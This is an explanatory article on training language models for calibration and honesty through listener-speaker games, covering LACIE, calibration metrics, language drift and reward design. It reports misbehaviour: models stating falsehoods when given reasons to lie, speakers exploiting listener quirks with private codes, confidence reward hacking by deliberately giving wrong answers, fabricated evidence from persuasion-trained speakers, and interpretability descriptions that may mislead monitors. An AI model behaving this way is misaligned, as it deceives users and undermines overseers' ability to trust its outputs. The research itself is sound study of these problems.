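# Training honesty and calibration through listener-speaker games between models

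## What a listener-speaker game is and what it should correct

A listener-speaker game trains a language model on how a reader responds to its statements. The model, called the speaker, makes a statement. The listener, which is a second model or a person, reads it and responds, for instance by accepting or rejecting it. The speaker's reward depends on that response. Researchers use these games to train models to sound sure when they are right and doubtful when they may be wrong.

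Listener-speaker games are meant to correct wrong answers that sound certain. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked Mistral-7B which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise". The model answered *I'm Your Woman* in one sentence, without expressing any doubt. The correct answer is *Dangerous Minds*, but a reader who didn't know that would find no reason in the wording to hesitate. The researchers showed Mistral-7B's answers to people who did not know the correct ones, and these people accepted 32 of the 42 wrong answers. A wrong answer that the listener accepts as correct is called a false accept.

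Mistral-7B is the speaker in this exchange, its sentence about the film is the statement, and the reader is the listener, whose response is to believe it. The only part missing is the reward, since nothing in the model's training up to then depended on what a reader would conclude from its words. A game adds that reward. Games differ mostly in what they reward and in the response the listener gives, which may be a yes or no, a probability, a forecast about a related question or a change from an earlier opinion. Some papers call the speaker a sender, prover or debater, and the listener a receiver, reader, verifier or judge. The idea is older than language models and goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which two players settle on what a signal means.

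### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

The Pfeiffer answer was inaccurate and overconfident. Whether it was also dishonest depends on what the model believed the answer to be.

A model is accurate when its claims are right, and calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers together, not of any single answer. A model is honest when it says what it believes, which requires a working definition of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, and a lie as a statement that contradicts this belief and is meant to be accepted by the reader.

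Accuracy, calibration and honesty can each occur without the others. A model that gets nine questions in ten right and claims certainty every time is accurate but badly calibrated. A model that consistently answers *I'm Your Woman* to every neutral question, and gives the user that same answer, is honest but wrong. A model can also be calibrated without being honest. If it can tell exactly which seven of its ten answers are right but reports 70% confidence in all ten, it misreports its belief about every answer even though its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy.

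Ren and colleagues also found that a model can be accurate without being honest. They gave 30 models prompts that supplied a reason to state something false, and no model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The distinction still matters for judging a training method, because a speaker can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

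### Explicit and implicit confidence

A speaker can express explicit confidence with a number ("I am 60% sure") or a phrase ("I'm fairly certain"). It can also express implicit confidence through an authoritative tone, extra detail or a story about how it learned the answer. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, Mistral-7B correctly said December and supported its answer by claiming to remember reading about the attack in school. The memory was made up, so it is not evidence for the answer, but a reader may treat it as evidence.

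The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are also a kind of confidence, but the reader never sees them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence stated in the text is not, or the other way round. In *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the sentence the user reads is always "The answer is X", and users who trust those sentences will be wrong 30% of the time. This is a good reason to put a listener into the training, because a listener can react to everything on the page, including the tone, which a score computed on a reported number misses.

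### Measuring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A lower ECE means better calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident on average and 75% right, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and 60% right, so there is no gap. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

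AUROC (the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. If it is right half the time and gives 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is almost 0.5.

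A proper scoring rule scores each forecast against the outcome so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Another is the logarithmic score, discussed below. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can bring it near zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

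### Why ordinary training leaves models overconfident

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then tune it to follow instructions and get answers right, a stage called post-training. Most of the overconfidence comes from this stage.

Base models are fairly well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated by this measure. The paper proposes that this is because next-word training removes easy errors. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from its most likely answer would improve its predictions, and training tends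 to make improvements this simple.

A calibrated base model still makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could in principle turn those errors into admissions that the model doesn't know, but it has mostly taught models to answer even when they don't know.

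Post-training harms calibration, as OpenAI documented for GPT-4 in 2023. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. In the worst case, the ECE of the small model Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.06 to 0.42. The researchers also showed models the same answer twice, once as the model's own and once as the user's. Models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the answer presented as their own, depending on how they were asked.

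One cause is a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with such a reward on a question-answering dataset. On six other datasets, its average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On the training dataset, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but accuracy had also risen from 40% to 63%, and a model that always sounds sure gets a lower ECE when it is right more often. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so the model's stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the same effect in another small model and reports that further training on example answers can restore calibration.

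Training on human ratings also pushes models towards overconfidence. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

All this stems from how the field scores models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

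Current models can hold back from guessing, though the most knowledgeable are not the best at it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of wrong guesses, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%.

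Stating a degree of confidence is a finer skill than declining to answer, and the recent evidence on how well models do it is thin and not encouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. One task can't settle the question. Calibration figures from developers could, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the published reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

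### What the reward pays for

Researchers use the game's results to train the speaker with one of two common methods. In reinforcement learning (RL), the speaker produces many statements, each gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), researchers assemble pairs of outputs, one better and one worse, and train the speaker to make the better one more likely relative to the other. These pairs come from the game. For example, a wrong answer that the listener rejected ranks above a wrong answer that the listener accepted.

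RL often includes a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the speaker's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Without this or a similar constraint, the speaker may drift towards odd text that works only on its training listener. Some researchers train without the penalty, as Damani and colleagues did.

The reward matters more than the method. Suppose a speaker thinks its answer is 60% likely to be right, and the listener adopts whatever probability the speaker states. If the reward is the listener's belief in the answer, the speaker does best by stating 100%, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

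Now suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability the listener gave to the actual outcome. That probability is q if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. The speaker's expected reward is then 0.6 × ln(q) + 0.4 × ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.6, where 0.6/q equals 0.4/(1 − q).

| Speaker states | Reward: listener's belief | Reward: logarithmic score | Reward: Brier score (negative) |
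|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 1.00 | minus infinity | −0.40 |

A speaker that is 60% confident loses almost no reward on average by reporting 50%, but loses a good deal by reporting 90%. The penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong is unlimited. This reward requires a ground-truth label, the right answer, for each training question. Rewarding the speaker for being believed is dangerous, but it is easier to do because it needs no labels.

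The logarithmic reward can also be exploited. It rewards accurate confidence but gives no extra credit for a correct answer, so a speaker can get the highest possible score by naming a film it is sure is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that a logarithmic score can push a model towards wrong answers for this reason.

The calculation also assumes that the listener copies the stated number, which real listeners don't do. If a listener has come to hear "90% sure" as 60%, a speaker who is 60% sure gets the highest expected logarithmic reward by saying "90% sure". The reward therefore calibrates the listener's belief rather than the number the speaker states. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train with this reward in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, and accordingly define calibration relative to a particular reader.

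Economists have a theory of listeners who discount what they hear. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows a fact and can say anything about it without penalty, and a listener who knows the speaker's incentives. In its best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to guess it exactly, and the speaker wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is zero, the speaker can report the number and the listener can believe it. If it is 0.1, the listener can't believe a precise report, because the speaker would inflate it. The speaker can then convey at most whether the number is below or above 0.3. If the amount is 0.25 or more, the speaker can convey nothing, and the listener does best to ignore the speaker.

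When messages don't directly affect either side's reward, they carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge. In a training game, the researcher sets the speaker's interests by choosing its reward. The logarithmic reward gives the speaker the same interest as a listener who wants to be right. The reward for belief gives the speaker an interest in being believed whether or not its claims are true, and a listener who understood this would ignore it. But the listener in a training run is often a fixed model that never learns what the speaker is rewarded for, so the speaker can keep gaining reward by exaggerating.

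## Reference games and language drift

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the speaker and listener have different interests. The earliest signalling games dealt with an easier case, in which the two have the same interests and only have to settle what the signals mean. When researchers trained neural networks on games of this kind, the networks soon learned to communicate with each other, but often in ways people couldn't understand. Starting with a speaker that already used ordinary English helped less than one might expect, because its words could lose their usual meaning and still get the right response from the listener used in training. This problem is known as language drift.

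### Lewis's lanterns and the Rational Speech Acts model

David Lewis set out signalling games in his book *Convention* (1969). His best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells, comes from the American Revolution. A church sexton in Boston knows whether the British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns, and either goes home or raises the matching alarm. One lantern means "by land" only because the sexton uses it that way and Revere expects him to, and the opposite code would have worked equally well.

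*Communication and Representation* (2020) notes that Lewis assumed common interest, common knowledge and rational choice on both sides. The sexton and Revere have a common interest, since both want to defeat the British, but that doesn't guarantee a useful code. If the sexton hung one lantern every night whatever he saw, Revere would do best to ignore the belfry, and the sexton would then gain nothing by changing his signals.

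Lewis's theory covers how signals get their meaning. People also read more into a word than it literally means, by considering why the speaker chose it. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put this reasoning into two equations, which became known as the Rational Speech Acts model. One describes the speaker and the other the listener:

P(word | object) = (1 / n(word)) ÷ (sum of 1 / n(w) over every word w that fits the object)

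P(object | word) = P(word | object) × P(object) ÷ (sum of the same product over all the objects)

Here n(word) is the number of objects in view that the word fits, so the speaker favours specific words. P(object) is the prior probability that the speaker will refer to the object, which is higher, for instance, when the object stands out.

Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who means the circle could say "blue", which fits two objects, or "circle", which fits one. The first equation gives "blue" a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1), or one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so "blue" has a probability of one half. If the objects are equally likely beforehand, the listener should assign the blue square a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, and the circle 40%.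 The listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

Frank and Goodman tested the equations on 745 people recruited online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use. Another group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word unfamiliar to the group, which measured how much each object stood out. A third group bet on the object after hearing a real word. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the third group's. The third group's correlation was 0.87 when the researchers excluded cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

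The paper's appendix, *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), derives the speaker's equation by assuming that the speaker wants to maximise the logarithm of the probability that a literal-minded listener gives to the intended object, minus a penalty for saying the word. Apart from the penalty, this is the logarithmic reward from the previous section. Frank and Goodman used it to describe how people talk, and later researchers used it, or simpler versions, to train networks.

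### Codes that only two networks share

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two small networks play a reference game, a signalling game in which the message has to pick out one thing from several. Both networks see the same two photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of object such as cats, apples and cars, but only the sender knows which photograph is the target. It sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver chooses a photograph. Both get a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and the networks learn only from the reward.

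After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. One type of sender used up to 58 of its 100 symbols, while the other used only two, even with 100 available. Those two corresponded roughly to living and non-living things. Two symbols can be enough because the sender sees both photographs and only has to convey which one has more of some property that the receiver can also detect.

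A person who saw the symbols would have no idea what they meant, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a person could understand them. As with the lanterns, swapping any two symbols in both networks leaves every reward unchanged. Hardly any of the codes that solve the game match English, and training has no tendency to find those few. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) describes an earlier example, Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" experiment, in which two robots left to talk to each other developed a language with little resemblance to any human one.

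Lazaridou and colleagues then tried to bring the code closer to English. The sender spent half its training playing the game and half learning to label photographs with their ordinary names, using the same symbols. The pair still communicated perfectly. The researchers then replaced the receiver with people, showing them each symbol as its English word. Most of the new pictures contained nothing the sender had learned to name, yet people picked the right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All ten people who saw the word "dolphin" chose a picture of the sea. The symbols had kept some of their English meaning, but people understood them much less reliably than the receiver did.

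### What happens when the speaker starts with English

The obvious remedy is to start with a speaker that already knows a human language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tried this with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. They first trained a model to write captions for the scenes, then used it as the speaker in a game where the listener had to tell the target scene from a similar one. In most runs the listener learned alongside the speaker. They tested each speaker with its own listener and with people, collecting 400 human guesses per speaker.

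| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code learned from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Caption model, no game training | 77% | 78% |
| Caption model trained on the game, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Caption model trained on the game, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption model, speaker learns to choose among captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, with a prediction of what the listener will choose | 83% | 86% |

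Training the caption model directly on the game improved its performance with its own listener but left it worse with people than a model with no game training. The KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, recovered less than half of the performance lost with people. The two speakers in the last rows did better because the game could not change how they wrote. A frozen caption model produced 20 candidate captions, and the speaker learned only which one to send. The speaker that did best with people chose by estimating which picture each caption would lead a listener to pick, much as the Rational Speech Acts speaker does.

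The paper distinguishes three kinds of drift, one of which is structural drift, a loss of grammar. After game training without a KL penalty, the speaker described one scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured structural drift by the log probability that a separate language model assigned to the captions. The average was −8.6 for the original caption model, −11.8 after game training with the KL penalty and −442 without it.

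In semantic drift, captions stay grammatical but their words stop matching the picture. One of the speakers that chose among ready-made captions sent "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. The researchers measured this drift with a language model that also sees the picture. The average log probability of the captions fell from −7.7 for the original caption model to −8.8 for this speaker, a small change. People still found the right picture from this speaker's captions 81% of the time, so drift this mild did little harm to the game, even though the tent caption was false.

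Pragmatic drift can happen even when every sentence is fluent and true. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the speaker only captions that people had written for the target picture. The speaker could not say anything ungrammatical or false, and could learn only which caption to send. At first, people succeeded 92% of the time with the chosen captions, and the training listener 88%. When the researchers also used the game to train the networks that process the pictures for the speaker and listener, the training listener's success rose to 96%, while people's fell to 88%. People's four-point drop is small and might partly be luck, but they had gone from four points ahead of the training listener to eight points behind it.

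In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which picture was the target. The listener trained with the speaker chose correctly because the sentence had gained an extra meaning for these two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Networks that learn together can add private meanings like this to ordinary English sentences.

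Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect, because the text still passes checks for grammar and truth. It shows up only when someone outside the training uses the text. It also matters most for training a model to express confidence. Suppose a speaker is right 95% of the time when it writes "I'm fairly sure," and its training listener has learned to read the phrase that way. The pair will get the full reward for calibration. But a person who takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% will trust the speaker too little. If the speaker were right 70% of the time and the person took the phrase to mean 95%, they would trust it too much.

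If the problem comes from two networks adapting to each other, freezing the listener should help. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human-written captions, froze it and retrained four of their speakers against it. Three did better with people than before, and one did slightly worse. One of the improved speakers rose from 81% to 86% with people but reached 93% with the frozen listener, so a gap remained. A frozen listener can't adapt to a speaker to form a private code, but the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks.

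### Overconfident listeners

A listener's worst flaw may be its confidence about messages it has no basis for interpreting. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, isolated this problem with ShapeWorld, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes. Each game has three pictures, one of which is the target, so random guessing is right 33% of the time. The researchers first trained listeners on correct descriptions such as "blue circle" and froze them. They then trained a speaker on 15,000 games to write messages of up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the target.

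They ran this with a small vocabulary of the 15 tokens that occur in ShapeWorld descriptions, and with a large one of the roughly 51,000 tokens used by GPT-2, a general language model. They tested each speaker on new games with its training listener and with a held-out listener that had taken no part in the speaker's training.

| Vocabulary | New games, training listener | New games, held-out listener | Tokens that belong to ShapeWorld |
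|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

The speaker with the large vocabulary looked slightly better when tested only with its training listener, but it was useless with any other. Its messages were strings of unrelated tokens that happened to push that listener towards the right picture. Testing on new games, the usual safeguard against overfitting, didn't reveal the problem because the speaker had overfitted to the listener, which was the same in the new games. Even the speaker with 15 tokens lost ten points when the listener changed.

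Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the listener's calibration. A listener that reads a string of unrelated tokens should give each of the three pictures about a third of the probability, but the single listener gave nearly all of it to one picture. It had been trained only on proper descriptions, so it had not learned to be uncertain about anything else. With 51,000 tokens to choose from, the speaker can try an enormous number of strange messages, and training keeps the ones that make the listener confident in the target.

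To fix this, the researchers replaced the single listener with an ensemble of listeners and averaged their probabilities. The listeners had different starting weights and training games, and each was at least 92% accurate on proper descriptions. They agree on those descriptions, but they confidently pick different pictures when given nonsense. Suppose one listener gives the target 98% for a nonsense message. With that listener alone, the speaker's reward is ln(0.98), or −0.02, which is almost perfect. If 30 listeners split evenly over the three pictures, their average for the target is 33% and the reward is −1.10. A proper description that gets 95% from all of them gives a reward of −0.05, so the speaker does better by using English.

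With 30 listeners, the share of tokens relevant to shapes or colours rose from 1% to 48%, though the speaker tended to repeat them. The gap between the training listeners and held-out ones closed as the ensemble grew. The share of relevant tokens can overstate the quality of the descriptions. The researchers point out that "red green shape" consists entirely of relevant tokens but may still be a bad description of a red shape. The held-out listeners were networks of the same design as the training listeners, and no people took part, so the result shows only that the messages carry over to similar networks.

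Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the ensemble with dropout, which takes less compute. Dropout switches off a random 10% of a network's units on each pass, and averaging many passes can imitate a group of different networks. But the listener with dropout stayed confident about nonsense, and the speaker's messages still failed with held-out listeners. Raising the rate to 20% or 30% didn't help either. Dropout probably failed because all the passes share one set of trained weights, so they make the same mistake about a strange message, whereas separately trained networks make different ones.

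### Frozen listeners, message costs and human tests since 2025

Two papers from 2025 moved these games to larger language models and added a penalty for long messages. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) used text instead of pictures. The speaker, a small language model called T5, reads a passage and summarises it. A frozen listener reads only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The speaker's reward is the overlap between that answer and the correct one, minus a length penalty in some runs. The researchers hoped that being understood would improve the speaker's grammar, as it may for children.

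Speakers that began with little language training ended up producing nonsense. Fully pretrained speakers learned to earn more reward, but without a length penalty they did so by copying more of the passage, and their summaries grew from about 50% of its length to more than 70%. With a strong length penalty, they dropped words such as "the" and "of" and wrote in the style of a telegram. The listener answered only slightly worse when such words were removed from the original passages, so grammar earned the speaker little reward. The models were small and the training short, so a larger run might do better. Still, the speaker will drop any feature of language if the penalty for including it is greater than the reward it earns by helping the listener understand.

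*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to develop private shorthand with the person it is talking to, as people do when "the patio on the eighth floor of the computer science building" becomes "the patio" by the second meeting. The speaker, Gemma-3-12B, is a model that handles text and images. It plays a game in which the same four pictures appear repeatedly, and it writes four descriptions of each target. Training uses a variant of preference optimisation. The preferred example is the shortest description that a listener model correctly matches to the target, and any that are longer or misunderstood are rejected.

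The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the speaker was rewarded only for success, its messages grew 7% longer over the game, and when it was rewarded only for brevity, a simulated listener guessed at close to chance. Shorthand does no harm here because the person sees it develop and is told after each guess which picture was right. In pragmatic drift, the speaker develops its shorthand with another network before any person joins.

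The newest work of this kind still finds a difference between machine listeners and people. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained speakers to describe an object in a photograph, then had people click on the object described. The original model's descriptions averaged 15.4 words, and people found the object 75.2% of the time. Rewarding success with an ordinary listener model raised the success rate to 86.0% but lengthened the descriptions to 18.1 words. They also built a listener that predicts where a person would look as each word arrives. A speaker rewarded for each word that moved the predicted gaze closer to the object averaged only 4.0 words, with 75.5% success. Human-written descriptions did better than all of these, averaging 3.4 words with 92.5% success.

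Wright and Suhr used the same word-by-word reward with a listener that had not learned from human gaze. In tests with a machine listener, the resulting speaker did about as well as the one trained on gaze. With people it scored 73.9%, slightly below the original model. This loss follows the same pattern as the collapse in ShapeWorld, and only the test with people revealed it. It is small by comparison, and a speaker that starts from a strong model and trains under a KL penalty has less room to drift.

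Drift also matters for tools meant to make AI systems easier to oversee. A natural language autoencoder trains one model to describe another model's internal activity in English, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description. This is in effect a reference game without rival pictures. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a good reconstruction can't show that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. If the first model always wrote "refuses" for "agrees" and the second reversed the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a person reading the description would understand the opposite of the truth.

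Denamganaï then looked for such private conventions in two released autoencoders by having a different reconstructor read their descriptions. He found them in the autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. The main problem, however, was that the descriptions from both conveyed too little information. Another language model that read them could barely tell a true account of a conversation from a false one that differed in a detail or two. It closed only 12% of the distance from chance to a perfect score for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, against 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Denamganaï predicted this, because training never requires a description to rule out a close alternative.

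### Shared meaning without honesty

In all the reference games, the researchers tell the speaker which picture is the target, so it has no doubt to express, and a phrase like "I think" would only waste words. In the summarising game, the speaker can see the whole passage. None of these games can teach a speaker to distinguish what it knows from what it is guessing.

The speaker also never gains by misleading the listener, since it loses the reward too when the listener chooses wrongly. Rewarding the listener's belief is the same here as rewarding its accuracy, because the belief that earns the speaker its reward is always true. The games are therefore a clean test of whether speaker and listener share a language, but not of honesty. The speaker's statements don't even have to be true, since "The tent is in the tree" earned full reward whenever the listener picked the right picture.

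Philosophers raised a similar objection to Lewis, who held that a group uses a language when its members keep up a convention of being truthful in it and trusting one another. Critics such as Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt that this convention would sustain itself. When everyone else drives on the right, almost everyone has a reason to do the same, to avoid a crash. But someone who wants others to believe something false has a reason to lie, even if everyone else is truthful and trusting.

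Vaduguru and colleagues give a practical example of this worry, in which a model trained to achieve its goal in few words might persuade a customer to buy a product by leaving out something important about it. Their own game gave the speaker no motive to mislead. LACIE keeps the speaker and listener of reference games, but its speaker answers trivia questions that it may get wrong, so it has some doubt to convey. Games that reward a speaker for changing the listener's mind also give it a motive to mislead, and speakers trained in them have fabricated evidence.

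## LACIE and confidence that a listener reads correctly

LACIE (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence) is a training method for questions whose answers the listener doesn't know and the speaker may not know either. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues train the speaker on whether each answer was right and whether a listener accepted it. The goal is for the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The method doesn't prescribe any wording, so training can affect anything in an answer that sways the listener.

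### From trivia questions to preference pairs

The researchers took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. They asked the base version of Mistral-7B to answer each one in a sentence or two, showing how confident it was and why. They sampled ten responses per question, with enough randomness that they differed. They then used a follow-up prompt to extract the short answer from each response. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched one of TriviaQA's accepted phrasings.

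The listener was also Mistral-7B, but prompted to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept an answer if it sounded confident. Even so, when speaker and listener were the same model, the listener accepted most of what the speaker wrote, so the researchers also removed the answer from the text. If the question was who wrote *Paradise Lost*, the listener then saw only that the speaker was "100% sure" or that it was guessing, not the name it gave.

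The listener gives a probability of accepting each response. The researchers converted this to a yes or no using a threshold of 0.66, the median probability in the training data. About half of all responses therefore count as accepted, however high the listener's probabilities are overall. In effect, the listener accepts a response if it sounds more confident than Mistral-7B usually does.

Each response now falls into one of four classes, which the researchers ranked:

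1. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects tie for best.
2. A right answer that the listener rejects comes next.
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepts is worst.

Suppose the question is who was Australia's first prime minister. "I'm very sure it was Edmund Barton" is right and sounds sure, so it ranks highest. "Maybe Alfred Deakin, I'm only guessing" is wrong and sounds unsure, so it ranks equally high. "Edmund Barton, confidence 25%" ranks below both, even though it is right, because a listener is likely to reject it. "It was Alfred Deakin, I've read his books" ranks last because it is wrong and convincing.

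The researchers paired responses to the same question whenever one ranked above the other. The ranking allows five kinds of pair, and they limited each kind to 2,757, the number available for the rarest, for a total of 13,785 pairs. They trained the speakers on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) for at most 250 steps, changing only a small set of added weights. The speakers were Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned chat version.

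Two of the five kinds of pair train only the speaker's confidence, because both responses are right or both are wrong. Two other kinds favour a right answer over a wrong one that the listener accepted. The last kind favours a wrong answer over a right one when both sound unsure, so 20% of the training data pushes the speaker away from the right answer.

### When it pays to sound sure

The paper only ranks the outcomes, but assigning them numbers shows what the ranking encourages. Let the two best outcomes be worth 1 and the worst 0. A right answer that the listener rejects is worth b, which is between 0 and 1.

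| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | b |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

Assume that the listener accepts an answer that sounds sure and rejects one that sounds doubtful. If the speaker's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

Sounding sure: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Sounding doubtful: p × b + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − b)

Sounding sure is better when p is greater than 1/(2 − b). With b = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. A speaker that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 on average by sounding sure and 0.7 by sounding doubtful. At 80%, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6. The threshold falls towards one half as b approaches 0 and rises towards 1 as b approaches 1. In their later test with people, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did use a numerical score, with +1 for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting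 a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this makes b 0.25 and the threshold 57%.

So the ranking discourages bluffing, since the speaker benefits from sounding sure only when its odds of being right are somewhat better than even. But above that threshold, it doesn't reward the speaker for expressing different levels of confidence. A speaker that is 70% likely to be right and one that is 99% likely to be right both do best by getting the listener to accept, so neither gains by sounding different from the other. The logarithmic reward described earlier would distinguish them.

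The tie for the highest reward creates a more serious problem, which the logarithmic reward shares. A speaker can get the full reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and sounding doubtful about it. If it is 80% sure the answer is Barton, an honest and confident answer has an expected reward of 0.8, while "Maybe Deakin, I'm only guessing" earns 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it happens on practical datasets when the reward allows it. One of their conditions for preventing it is that a low-confidence right answer must earn at least as much as a low-confidence wrong one, but LACIE gives the wrong one more.

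The problem is easy to fix in theory by scoring a right answer that the listener accepts as 1, any answer it rejects as 0.5, and a wrong answer it accepts as −0.5. The speaker still benefits from sounding sure only when its probability of being right is above two thirds, but a deliberate error never scores higher than an honest attempt.

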